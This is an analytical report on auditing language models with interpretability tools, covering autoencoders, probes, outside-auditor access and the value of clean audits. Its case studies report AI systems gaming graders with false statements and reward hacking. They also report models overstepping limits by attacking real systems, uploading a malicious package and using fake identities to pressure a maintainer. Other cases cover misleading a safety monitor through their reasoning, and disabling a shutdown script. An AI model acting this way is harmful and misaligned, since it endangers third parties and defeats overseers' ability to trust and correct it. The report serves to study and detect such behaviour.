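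The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This case has the strongest check of the Opus 4.6 cases, because anyone with access to the data can confirm, without trusting the autoencoder, that the examples exist. To prove that the examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would need to train a version of the model without them.

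The case of the faulty calculator is less settled. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Deception also appeared in them, which would be more worrying, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

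They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and its estimated contribution outweighed that of the feature for the tool's 92. This supports the explanation of where the answer came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead anyone. The evidence about intent is still the position of a few words in descriptions that often contain false claims.

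Opus 4.6 also had a habit that the researchers called answer thrashing. Its calculations repeatedly gave the right answer, such as 24, but it kept writing a wrong one, such as 48, and its text sounded increasingly frustrated. The researchers had already suspected that the model had memorised an incorrect answer to the problem before they used the autoencoder to investigate, and the results supported that explanation.

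A fourth example concerns ordinary behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" at the end of that first line, before the model had started the second. The researchers tested this by editing the description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then had the rebuilding model convert both versions into activations. The difference between the two gave them a direction for steering:

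$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $z$ is a description, $AR$ is the rebuilding model, $h$ is the target's activation at the end of the line, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

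### Guessing the causes without a tool

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these four causes could be guessed without the autoencoder. They described each behaviour to an older Claude model without mentioning its cause and asked for its five best explanations, repeating this ten times. A judge model then found the first explanation that matched the published one. Both older models finished training before the autoencoder paper appeared, so they could not have memorised its answers.

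| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answers | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

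These results seriously weaken the claim that the tool supplied ideas nobody would otherwise have had. They may also make guessing look easier than it was, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and even a fair summary leaves out irrelevant details that an investigator has to sort through. On the other hand, the models had only a short description, while a real auditor could read the conversation and try variations of the prompt.

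Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend the autoencoder as a way to generate hypotheses when auditors have only vague ideas about a transcript. They were struck by how early its descriptions presented the user as Russian, and they find it hard to imagine a question that would have drawn the same observation from an activation oracle. Karvonen and colleagues reply that for other common findings, such as evaluation awareness, auditors start with the hypothesis and the tool only corroborates it. They agree that generating hypotheses is valuable for other work, such as searching many transcripts for anything unusual.

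The language case suggests a more modest benefit. An auditor could easily guess that the training data was faulty, but would also have several other explanations to check, each of which takes work. Seeing that the model had settled on Russian so early made it more plausible that prompts and replies were mismatched in the training data. How much time this saved is unknown, because nobody repeated the investigation without the autoencoder.

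### Breaking a rule and knowing it

During training, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Its written output included no reasoning about this. The autoencoder's descriptions represented the model as thinking about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it. Anthropic's summary is that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

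Anyone who read the script could see both the macro and the false statement about it. The autoencoder added a motive, which is the hardest part to verify. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that when the model broke rules, interpretability tools regularly showed representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even if its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The summary also reports that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

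Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this kind of reasoning about rewards in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. As in the couplet experiment, they edited the description, changing "rewarded" to "penalised", and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the steering can't have worked simply by making a particular word more likely.

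This is better evidence of a hidden motive than a description alone, but the behaviour is fragile. Changing the reward's size greatly altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the effect did not appear in the public version of the model. The behaviour also came from an invented test. Nobody has used the same method to show that Mythos Preview added its false line to fool a grader.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The card still describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and only slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. Karvonen and colleagues observe that system cards use interpretability tools mainly for questions with no known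 answer, such as whether a model has unstated negative emotions, and hedge most of the examples.

### An attack in a supposed simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. It later found a fourth. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

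In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. In its July report, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that judgement. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

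The revision is based mostly on experiments that needed no access to activations. In one experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

In another experiment, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the attack and changed what it had seen. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a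 simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic also used the natural-language autoencoder and the template lens, or T-lens, to look for doubts that the model had not expressed. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. Anthropic applied the autoencoder to a second incident as well, in which an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 had decided that the internet was a sealed replica and had broken into a stranger's system.

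| Model | What the researchers looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | T-lens: words such as "perhaps" while the model called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5 | Autoencoder: signs that the environment was real, in actions where the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions | None reported |
| Mythos 5 | Autoencoder: rationalising, in answers that denied any harm | 103 of 2,430 answers | None reported |
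| Research model | Autoencoder: rationalising, in answers where it said it would not attack real targets but carried on | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

The 44 actions are hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder would describe a simulated environment as real. The researchers did exclude cases where the nearby text already contained doubts about the simulation. They also offer an innocent explanation for the rationalising answers. A model that is writing an argument for carrying on will produce activations that fit the phrase "building a justification for continuing", whether or not it believes the argument.

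The research model's results include a more useful comparison, but it may be a small one. The model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against real targets, and then carried on in 210 of them. If the comparison used only the other 15, a signal that appeared at the same 5% rate in both groups would be absent from all 15 about half the time:

$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

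Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly suggest" a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. Anthropic's main conclusion, that the models read evidence in whatever way let them continue, does not depend on these results. The researchers trust written reasoning and answers to questions most, because they have the most experience with those methods. They are less certain about resampling and interpretability.

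In a third incident, prompt edits alone showed what influenced the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading of pages. A direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

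Interpretability also had no reported role in tracing the behaviour to training. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that when training Mythos 5, it had left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. On a 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

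The incident shows why auditors want evidence other than a model's own words. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the actions as having no real stakes. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. This was far simpler than reading activations, but it did not work for the research model, whose actions alone gave the monitor too little information to recognise the harm.

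### Investigations outside Anthropic

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the model's 43 runs as affected. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

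In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model by running simulated versions of the exercise, reading its written reasoning and questioning it directly. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

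These findings closely match what Anthropic reported about the same model in the PyPI incident. The outside investigators based their conclusion on the model's behaviour and answers, which suggests that the activation findings were not needed to reach it. However, the two investigations covered different incidents, so they are not a controlled comparison.

Interpretability methods may be needed more for a question that is still open. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating,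 correctly, that the environment was simulated. One way to test the institute's concern would be to steer them to suppress evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had much less to work with when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It had transcripts but could not query the main model. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

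Transcripts can establish who did what, but motives are harder to establish from them. METR did not have access to the model, so it could not restart an agent with different evidence, ask it a follow-up question or examine its activations. Its account of the agents' motive depends on what they wrote and did, and Anthropic's July report had made an error by trusting a model's written reasoning. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

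Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack to study its cause. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack in this copy, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in task scoring did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that such training makes similar attacks more likely, although it can't show what drove OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's best-known use of interpretability concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on material such as insecure code and incorrect health advice, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly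 to text in the voice of morally questionable characters.

The researchers tested the feature by strengthening it in the original model, which made that model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models, which made them behave better. This is stronger causal evidence than Anthropic had for its incidents. The feature also offers an explanation for the bad answers that the answers alone would not have established. The case falls between a planted flaw and a natural one, since the researchers chose the harmful training data but not the persona that resulted. They also knew which models were misaligned before they examined the models' internals.

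*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, investigated reports that models including Gemini 2.5 Pro would disable a shutdown script to finish their tasks. Some people had taken this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, both interpretability researchers, explained the behaviour without looking inside the model. They read its reasoning and edited the prompt, and the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. As with Opus 4.7, the important question was how the model interpreted its instructions, and the researchers answered it directly by changing the instructions.

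### Misses that nobody reports

Successful cases do not show how often a method catches the flaws that are there. If auditors catch $c$ flaws and miss $m$, that rate is

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{c}{c + m}$$

Case reports describe flaws that auditors caught and almost never those they missed. Five published successes would mean a catch rate of 50% if auditors had missed five other flaws, but 5% if they had missed 95. Researchers also have little reason to write up failed attempts on known problems, such as an autoencoder that produced nothing of interest, so even the record of those attempts is incomplete.

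The pre-release audit of Mythos 5 is a rare documented miss. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The problem may be less the tools than the situations in which Anthropic used them. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so it had no activations from such an exercise to read. The system card did report a relevant interpretability finding, that the model represented its reckless actions as transgressive, but this did not lead Anthropic to expect an attack on real systems.

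Anthropic's first search of transcripts for further incidents missed a set of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. For the next search, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. The known incidents gave the company a way to check the search, though four are too few to estimate its catch rate precisely.

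Researchers could test activation readers in a similar way by mixing transcripts of known incidents with harmless runs and asking auditors to identify the incidents. That would measure false alarms as well as misses. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can build on its analysis, but only someone who can run the model can recompute the activations.

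## Access, cost and proof as limits on practical use

In nearly all the white-box experiments described so far, the researchers had trained the model themselves, downloaded it, or worked for the company that made it. An outside auditor has to negotiate for access first. Even a developer's own auditors need tools that fit each new model and have to decide how much to trust a clean result.

### Who can see inside a frontier model

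Anyone can download an open model such as Llama or Gemma and read all of its activations. The companies with the most capable models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can examine their internals only if the developer agrees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. Apollo Research notes that developers grant access before a release voluntarily. METR could not even send prompts to the main model when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

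Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, and commercial products usually surround the model with filters. An auditor who sees only the final replies can't tell whether the model behaved well or a filter caught its bad answer, and the difference matters if someone later steals the weights or gets around the filter. Auditors who can train the model further can also look for abilities that prompts alone don't bring out.

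The audits described earlier support this case, but what helped most in them was further training, access to the training data and raw text completion. All three require more access than an ordinary chat window offers, but an auditor could use them without reading activations.

The natural-language autoencoder helped auditing agents most when they lacked the training data, which outside auditors are unlikely to get. But building the tool starts with two copies of the target model, so an outside auditor would have to ask the developer to build it or get permission for far more than read access to the model.

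### Why developers refuse, and some ways round it

Developers have technical reasons to worry about revealing activations. With enough of them, an auditor could reconstruct the output matrix $W_U$, which turns final activations into token scores. Suppose an activation has 5,000 numbers. An auditor records 5,000 independent final activations (after the rescaling step) as the columns of a matrix $H$, and the matching scores as the columns of $S$. The auditor can then work out the output matrix exactly:

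$$S = W_U H \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_U = S H^{-1}$$

About ten pages of text would supply enough tokens. The same algebra doesn't work on the layers before the last step, because they are not linear, but a competitor could train its own model to imitate the recorded activations. Handing over the weights is even riskier, because thieves could then steal them from a second place.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the result as an impasse in which evaluators need the internals but developers will not expose trade secrets. It proposes running the evaluation with confidential computing, in which a processor protects a program's memory even from the machine's owner. The evaluator would receive signals calculated from the model's internals through a standard interface, but never the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information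 could leave, which could block the calculation above because the evaluator would never take away 5,000 complete activations.

This design suits probes and lenses, which reduce an activation to a score or a few words. It seems less suited to retraining the model or searching its training data. Casper and colleagues had suggested less technical safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements and secure rooms on the developer's premises, where an auditor could do a wider range of work.

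Apollo Research proposes involving third parties in the training process through what it calls a training-run assessment. They would examine saved copies of the model from different stages of its later training, along with the example data, training tasks and reward signals. They would also review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. Earlier copies could help because further training can make a model stop confessing to behaviours it still has, as happened with the AuditBench models. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal.

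Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training behind each new frontier model. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by agreeing to let METR see more transcripts and interview its employees, but it agreed only after incidents had occurred.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, according to Charnock and colleagues, does not specify what this means in practice. If a developer argued that a chat interface was enough and an evaluator argued for access to the model's activations, the code's wording would not settle the dispute.

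### The American commitment to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI business signed as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

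The accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a board committee receives the reports. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

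In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job more broadly, as "to monitor model safety". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

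None of these accounts mentions white-box access to weights, activations or training data, or a minimum level of access of any kind. The accord's question is about the company's controls rather than the model. An auditor could answer it by checking logs, interviewing staff and confirming that the monitoring runs as described, without examining the model. The reported terms don't prevent a company from offering more access.

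Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, a firm might help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. She wants reports to state what the auditors examined and what they excluded. For an alignment audit, that would include whether they saw the model's activations.

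### Building tools for every new model

Each network learns its own way of representing information, so a tool trained on one model's activations does not usually work on an unrelated model. Training new tools can take large amounts of data and computation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls it the largest open set of such tools so far. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters to make it, compared with 27 billion parameters in the largest Gemma 3 model.

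In a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters and 60 layers, where each activation is 5,000 numbers stored at two bytes each, one activation takes up 10 kilobytes. Storing the activations from every layer for a billion tokens of text would take about 600 terabytes, and training an autoencoder well can require several billion tokens. An autoencoder with 100,000 features has two matrices of 5,000 by 100,000, or about a billion weights in all. Autoencoders for all 60 layers would have about 60 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself.

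The other tools require very different amounts of computation. The table compares them on the same hypothetical model, counting one multiplication per parameter for each token and leaving out smaller computations.

| Method | Numbers to train for this model | Computation per token read, compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 5,001 | One six-millionth |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer | 1 billion | One sixtieth |
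| Second model of the same size, judging the text | None | About the same |
| Natural-language autoencoder, writing 150 tokens per activation | Up to 60 billion | About 150 times as much |

Training costs need not rule out the newer tools, since a company that trains large models can build activation oracles and the Jacobian lens for very little money. The natural-language autoencoder costs much more to run. At 150 tokens per description, describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would mean generating 150,000 tokens. Auditors therefore usually sample a few positions and may miss the important one.

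Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gemma Scope 2 appeared about nine months after the Gemma 3 models it was built for, and frontier developers now replace their models faster than that. A developer with its own tools and staff can work faster, but an outside auditor who gets access shortly before a release can't spend months building autoencoders.

Some interpretability work carries over when a new model version is made by further training an old one. Neel Nanda expects that tools will usually keep working unless the further training uses a sizeable fraction of the original compute or is designed to defeat them. A reader objected that future models may keep learning while in use, which would quickly make any interpretation outdated. Nanda replied that a company paying for continuous training could also afford to update its tools regularly.

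Auditors also need to know how well a tool works on the new model. AuditBench used 896 runs for each tool, or about 22 million tokens of agent output at 25,000 tokens per run. That is affordable, but the results apply to models made from Llama 3.3. To get comparable figures for a new frontier model, someone would have to plant flaws in copies of it, train the copies not to confess, and repeat the audits. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can do this.

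### Monitoring at low cost

Probes use so little compute that they can run all the time. On the hypothetical model, a probe adds 5,000 multiplications to the 30 billion the model already performs for each token. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) makes the commercial case for running probes continuously. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the figures it reports.

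Goodfire's researchers found a direction in activation space by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked for ordinary internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only on the speed test. The company reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and detect cases missed by language models that read the target's written reasoning. It calls using a second language model as a judge "slow and prohibitively expensive" at this scale.

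The company also reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open models and three benchmarks it used. Its examples of reward hacking include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. Counting only completed cheating would probably give lower rates, so comparing these figures with another company's requires checking what each company counted.

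Even a very cheap monitor creates work for whoever checks its alarms. A probe that raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless transcripts would flag about 4.8 million of them in a collection as large as the one Anthropic searched for further security incidents. A language model could review that many, but people could not. Having a second model read everything may be too expensive, as Goodfire argues, but Anthropic's search shows that a model can read what a cheaper filter selects.

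Probes cost little to run, and a company can use them to watch for reward hacking in every training run, but not to discover a flaw that no one has thought of. The tools meant for discovery are expensive, and an auditor usually runs them on a small sample of text.

### How much a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing could mean that the model is sound or that the auditor missed the flaw. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how often the method finds flaws that are there. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that a method finds a share $s$ of these flaws and never accuses a sound model. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model has a flaw even though its audit was clean:

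$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9}$$

In AuditBench, the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs with its best tool and 22% with its worst. If 100 of 1,000 models had a flaw, and audits caught flaws at these rates without flagging any sound models, the best tool would miss 42 flawed models and the worst would miss 78. About 4.5% of the 942 models that passed with the best tool would be flawed, compared with about 8% of the 978 that passed with the worst. The rate before any audit was 10%, so the worst tool would barely change it.

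| Share of flaws found | Flaws missed, out of 100 | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 78 | 8.0% |
| 58% | 42 | 4.5% |
| 91% | 9 | 1.0% |
| 99.1% | 0.9 | 0.1% |

An auditor would need to find about 91% of flaws to reduce the risk to 1%. No tool in AuditBench came near that rate across all 56 models.

It is generous to assume that the method never flags a sound model. Suppose the better method wrongly flagged 30% of sound models. The chance of a flaw after a clean audit would rise to 6.3%, because fewer sound models would pass. More than four in five flags would also be wrong. The auditors in the sandbagging game did worse in their first report, which flagged all three benign models.

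Repeating an audit helps only if the second audit can find flaws the first missed. If two audits each found 58% of flaws and their misses were independent, a model that passed both would have a 1.9% chance of having a flaw. But AuditBench runs on the same behaviour tended to succeed or fail together. If the second audit missed exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance would be 4.5%, the same as after one audit.

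Adding a weak method that fails for different reasons can help more than running a strong one again. Combining the 58% method with an independent one that finds only 22% would lower the chance to 3.5%. This is a good reason to add interpretability to an audit even when it does worse than questioning the model. It is not known whether the two methods' misses are independent, since a flaw that rarely shows in behaviour may also rarely show in the activations an auditor happens to read.

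All these figures assume that auditors find real flaws as often as planted ones. If a method could not detect some kind of flaw, a clean audit using it would not be evidence that the model was free of such flaws.

### Whether interpretability can prove absence

AISI describes the evaluation of AI models as a new and rapidly evolving science, too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. Some researchers hoped that interpretability would eventually make certification possible. They argued that a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder. Overseers who understood that processing could confirm that it contained no deception.

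Nanda used to accept this argument but rejected it in 2025. In his view, people who make it judge questioning by a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors. Finding a deceptive mechanism tells an auditor something definite, but an auditor who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. Any part they left unexplained could contain it.

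One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round the problem by building a new one from only the parts they understood. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. Nanda doubted that the method would work even in principle. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction depends on the exact strength of every feature, and those strengths may carry information that the labels don't describe. A model rebuilt from features that researchers thought they understood could therefore still contain the flaw.

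Another reply was that overseers don't need a complete inventory. If each generation of models helps to build the next, overseers might only need to know whether deception is becoming more or less common. Measuring a change is easier than proving absence, and the activation readings of evaluation awareness were more reliable for telling whether it had risen or fallen than for measuring its level. But those readings compared results within one model. Comparing two generations would require a tool that missed the same share of deception in both, and a newer model might be better at hiding it.

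A third reader pointed to a probe that had caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in tests. In the example above, a method that found 95% of flaws would leave about a 0.6% chance of a flaw after a clean audit. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. The two positions are compatible, because a probe can fall well short of proof and still be very useful if it keeps most of its accuracy on unplanted flaws. But the deception probe in the sandbagging game was unreliable even on planted flaws, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a probe will stay accurate on flaws nobody planted.

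Nanda thinks no current approach will give very reliable protection against a system far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining interpretability with other imperfect methods that make different errors. For the less powerful systems that come first, he would rank reading a model's written reasoning above interpretability.

Experiments with planted flaws may also overstate how well questioning works. Companies train their commercial models heavily to sound helpful and honest, while researchers put less effort into this for model organisms. A reader of Nanda's argument suggested that the outputs of real models may therefore be less revealing than those of model organisms, and their internals more revealing by comparison. The tests on naturally occurring behaviour, in which activation readers gave no uplift, don't support this, but they concerned minor oddities that nobody had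 trained the models to conceal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up (quoted by Axios).

### Evidence that persuades other people

An auditor who finds a problem has to convince people who can act on it. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely. Its *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will seldom be enough on its own to prompt expensive responses, such as withdrawing a model from use.

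Redwood gives the example of a tool that predicts that an AI's action will have very bad consequences, and that these are unlikely to be an accident. No human can understand how the harm would come about, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this prediction would persuade the relevant people, however strong the theory and experiments behind the tool. It has the same doubt about a deception probe that gives higher scores when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. People would want to see the model do something they could recognise as bad.

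The sandbagging game provides some support for this, even though its auditors were specialists. They distrusted the probe that pointed to Cedar and changed their minds only when they saw behavioural evidence, a jump in Cedar's test scores. Anthropic's revised account of the Mythos 5 incident also relied mainly on behaviour. A company's board or a regulator would probably find activation results even harder to judge.

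Redwood accepts that internals can help in other ways. A tool might lead auditors to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, which they could then show to others. Redwood warns auditors not to search too hard, because enough effort might make any model look misaligned. Internals can also support one interpretation of behaviour already observed, for instance by helping to show whether an AI that sabotaged a research project did so deliberately. If internal readings reliably predicted what a model did next, people might come to accept them on that basis.

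One reader took the argument as a challenge to researchers to explain more clearly to decision-makers what a suspicious probe score means and why it is alarming. That might be possible for a probe with a long record of correct warnings, but it would be harder for a tool with an unknown false alarm rate on real models, because decision-makers would be right to hesitate.

Detecting misalignment can also be useful when the evidence doesn't persuade everyone. The developer's staff could take more precautions with a model they suspected, or use the detector to study which changes in training remove the problem. Redwood also considers training against a detector if it is robust enough. One reader objected that the model might learn to hide the same misalignment from the detector, and asked whether any detector could be robust enough to prevent this. It is safer to keep at least one detector out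 of training, so that auditors have a check the model has not learned to pass.

Redwood also suggests agreeing on the response in advance. A company could sign a contract that required it to act if a specified internal test gave a specified result. People who disagree about how likely misalignment is might still accept such a contract, since those who think it unlikely would not expect to have to act. The argument over whether the evidence is good enough would then take place before anyone knew the result. The American accord, as reported, has no such trigger. It commits companies to fix issues their auditors identify, but it doesn't settle whether a suspicious activation counts as one.

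## Whether the results form a trend that can be extrapolated

People who forecast AI capabilities often plot benchmark scores against time and extend the line. To do this for audits, they would need scores on one measure at several dates. The gains would have to come from the interpretability tools, since a more capable investigator can score higher with the same tools. The test models would also have to resemble those auditors will face later, or the trend would not apply to those audits.

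Most published results are a poor basis for extrapolation for more than one reason. Sheshadri and colleagues ran AuditBench, the broadest test of whole audits, with a single investigator model, and nobody has published a later round to compare with theirs. CHIVE, the test on naturally occurring behaviour, has no earlier results for comparison. The targets were mostly small or ageing models with planted flaws, and flaws planted in more realistic ways tended to be harder to find.

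### One model at three dates

The longest series of results comes from audits of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic trained to exploit reward-model errors. People audited it in March 2025, AI agents did so in July 2025, and AI agents with natural-language autoencoders did so in May 2026.

| Date | Investigator | Access and tools | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Three teams of people | Weights and training data; two teams also had sparse autoencoders | Explain the quirks and identify over 90% of the errors | 3 of 3 |
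| March 2025 | One team of people | Chat only | Same | 0 of 1 |
| July 2025 | Agent, single runs | Chat, data search, autoencoder trained on the target's own data | Anthropic's first automated grader | 13% |
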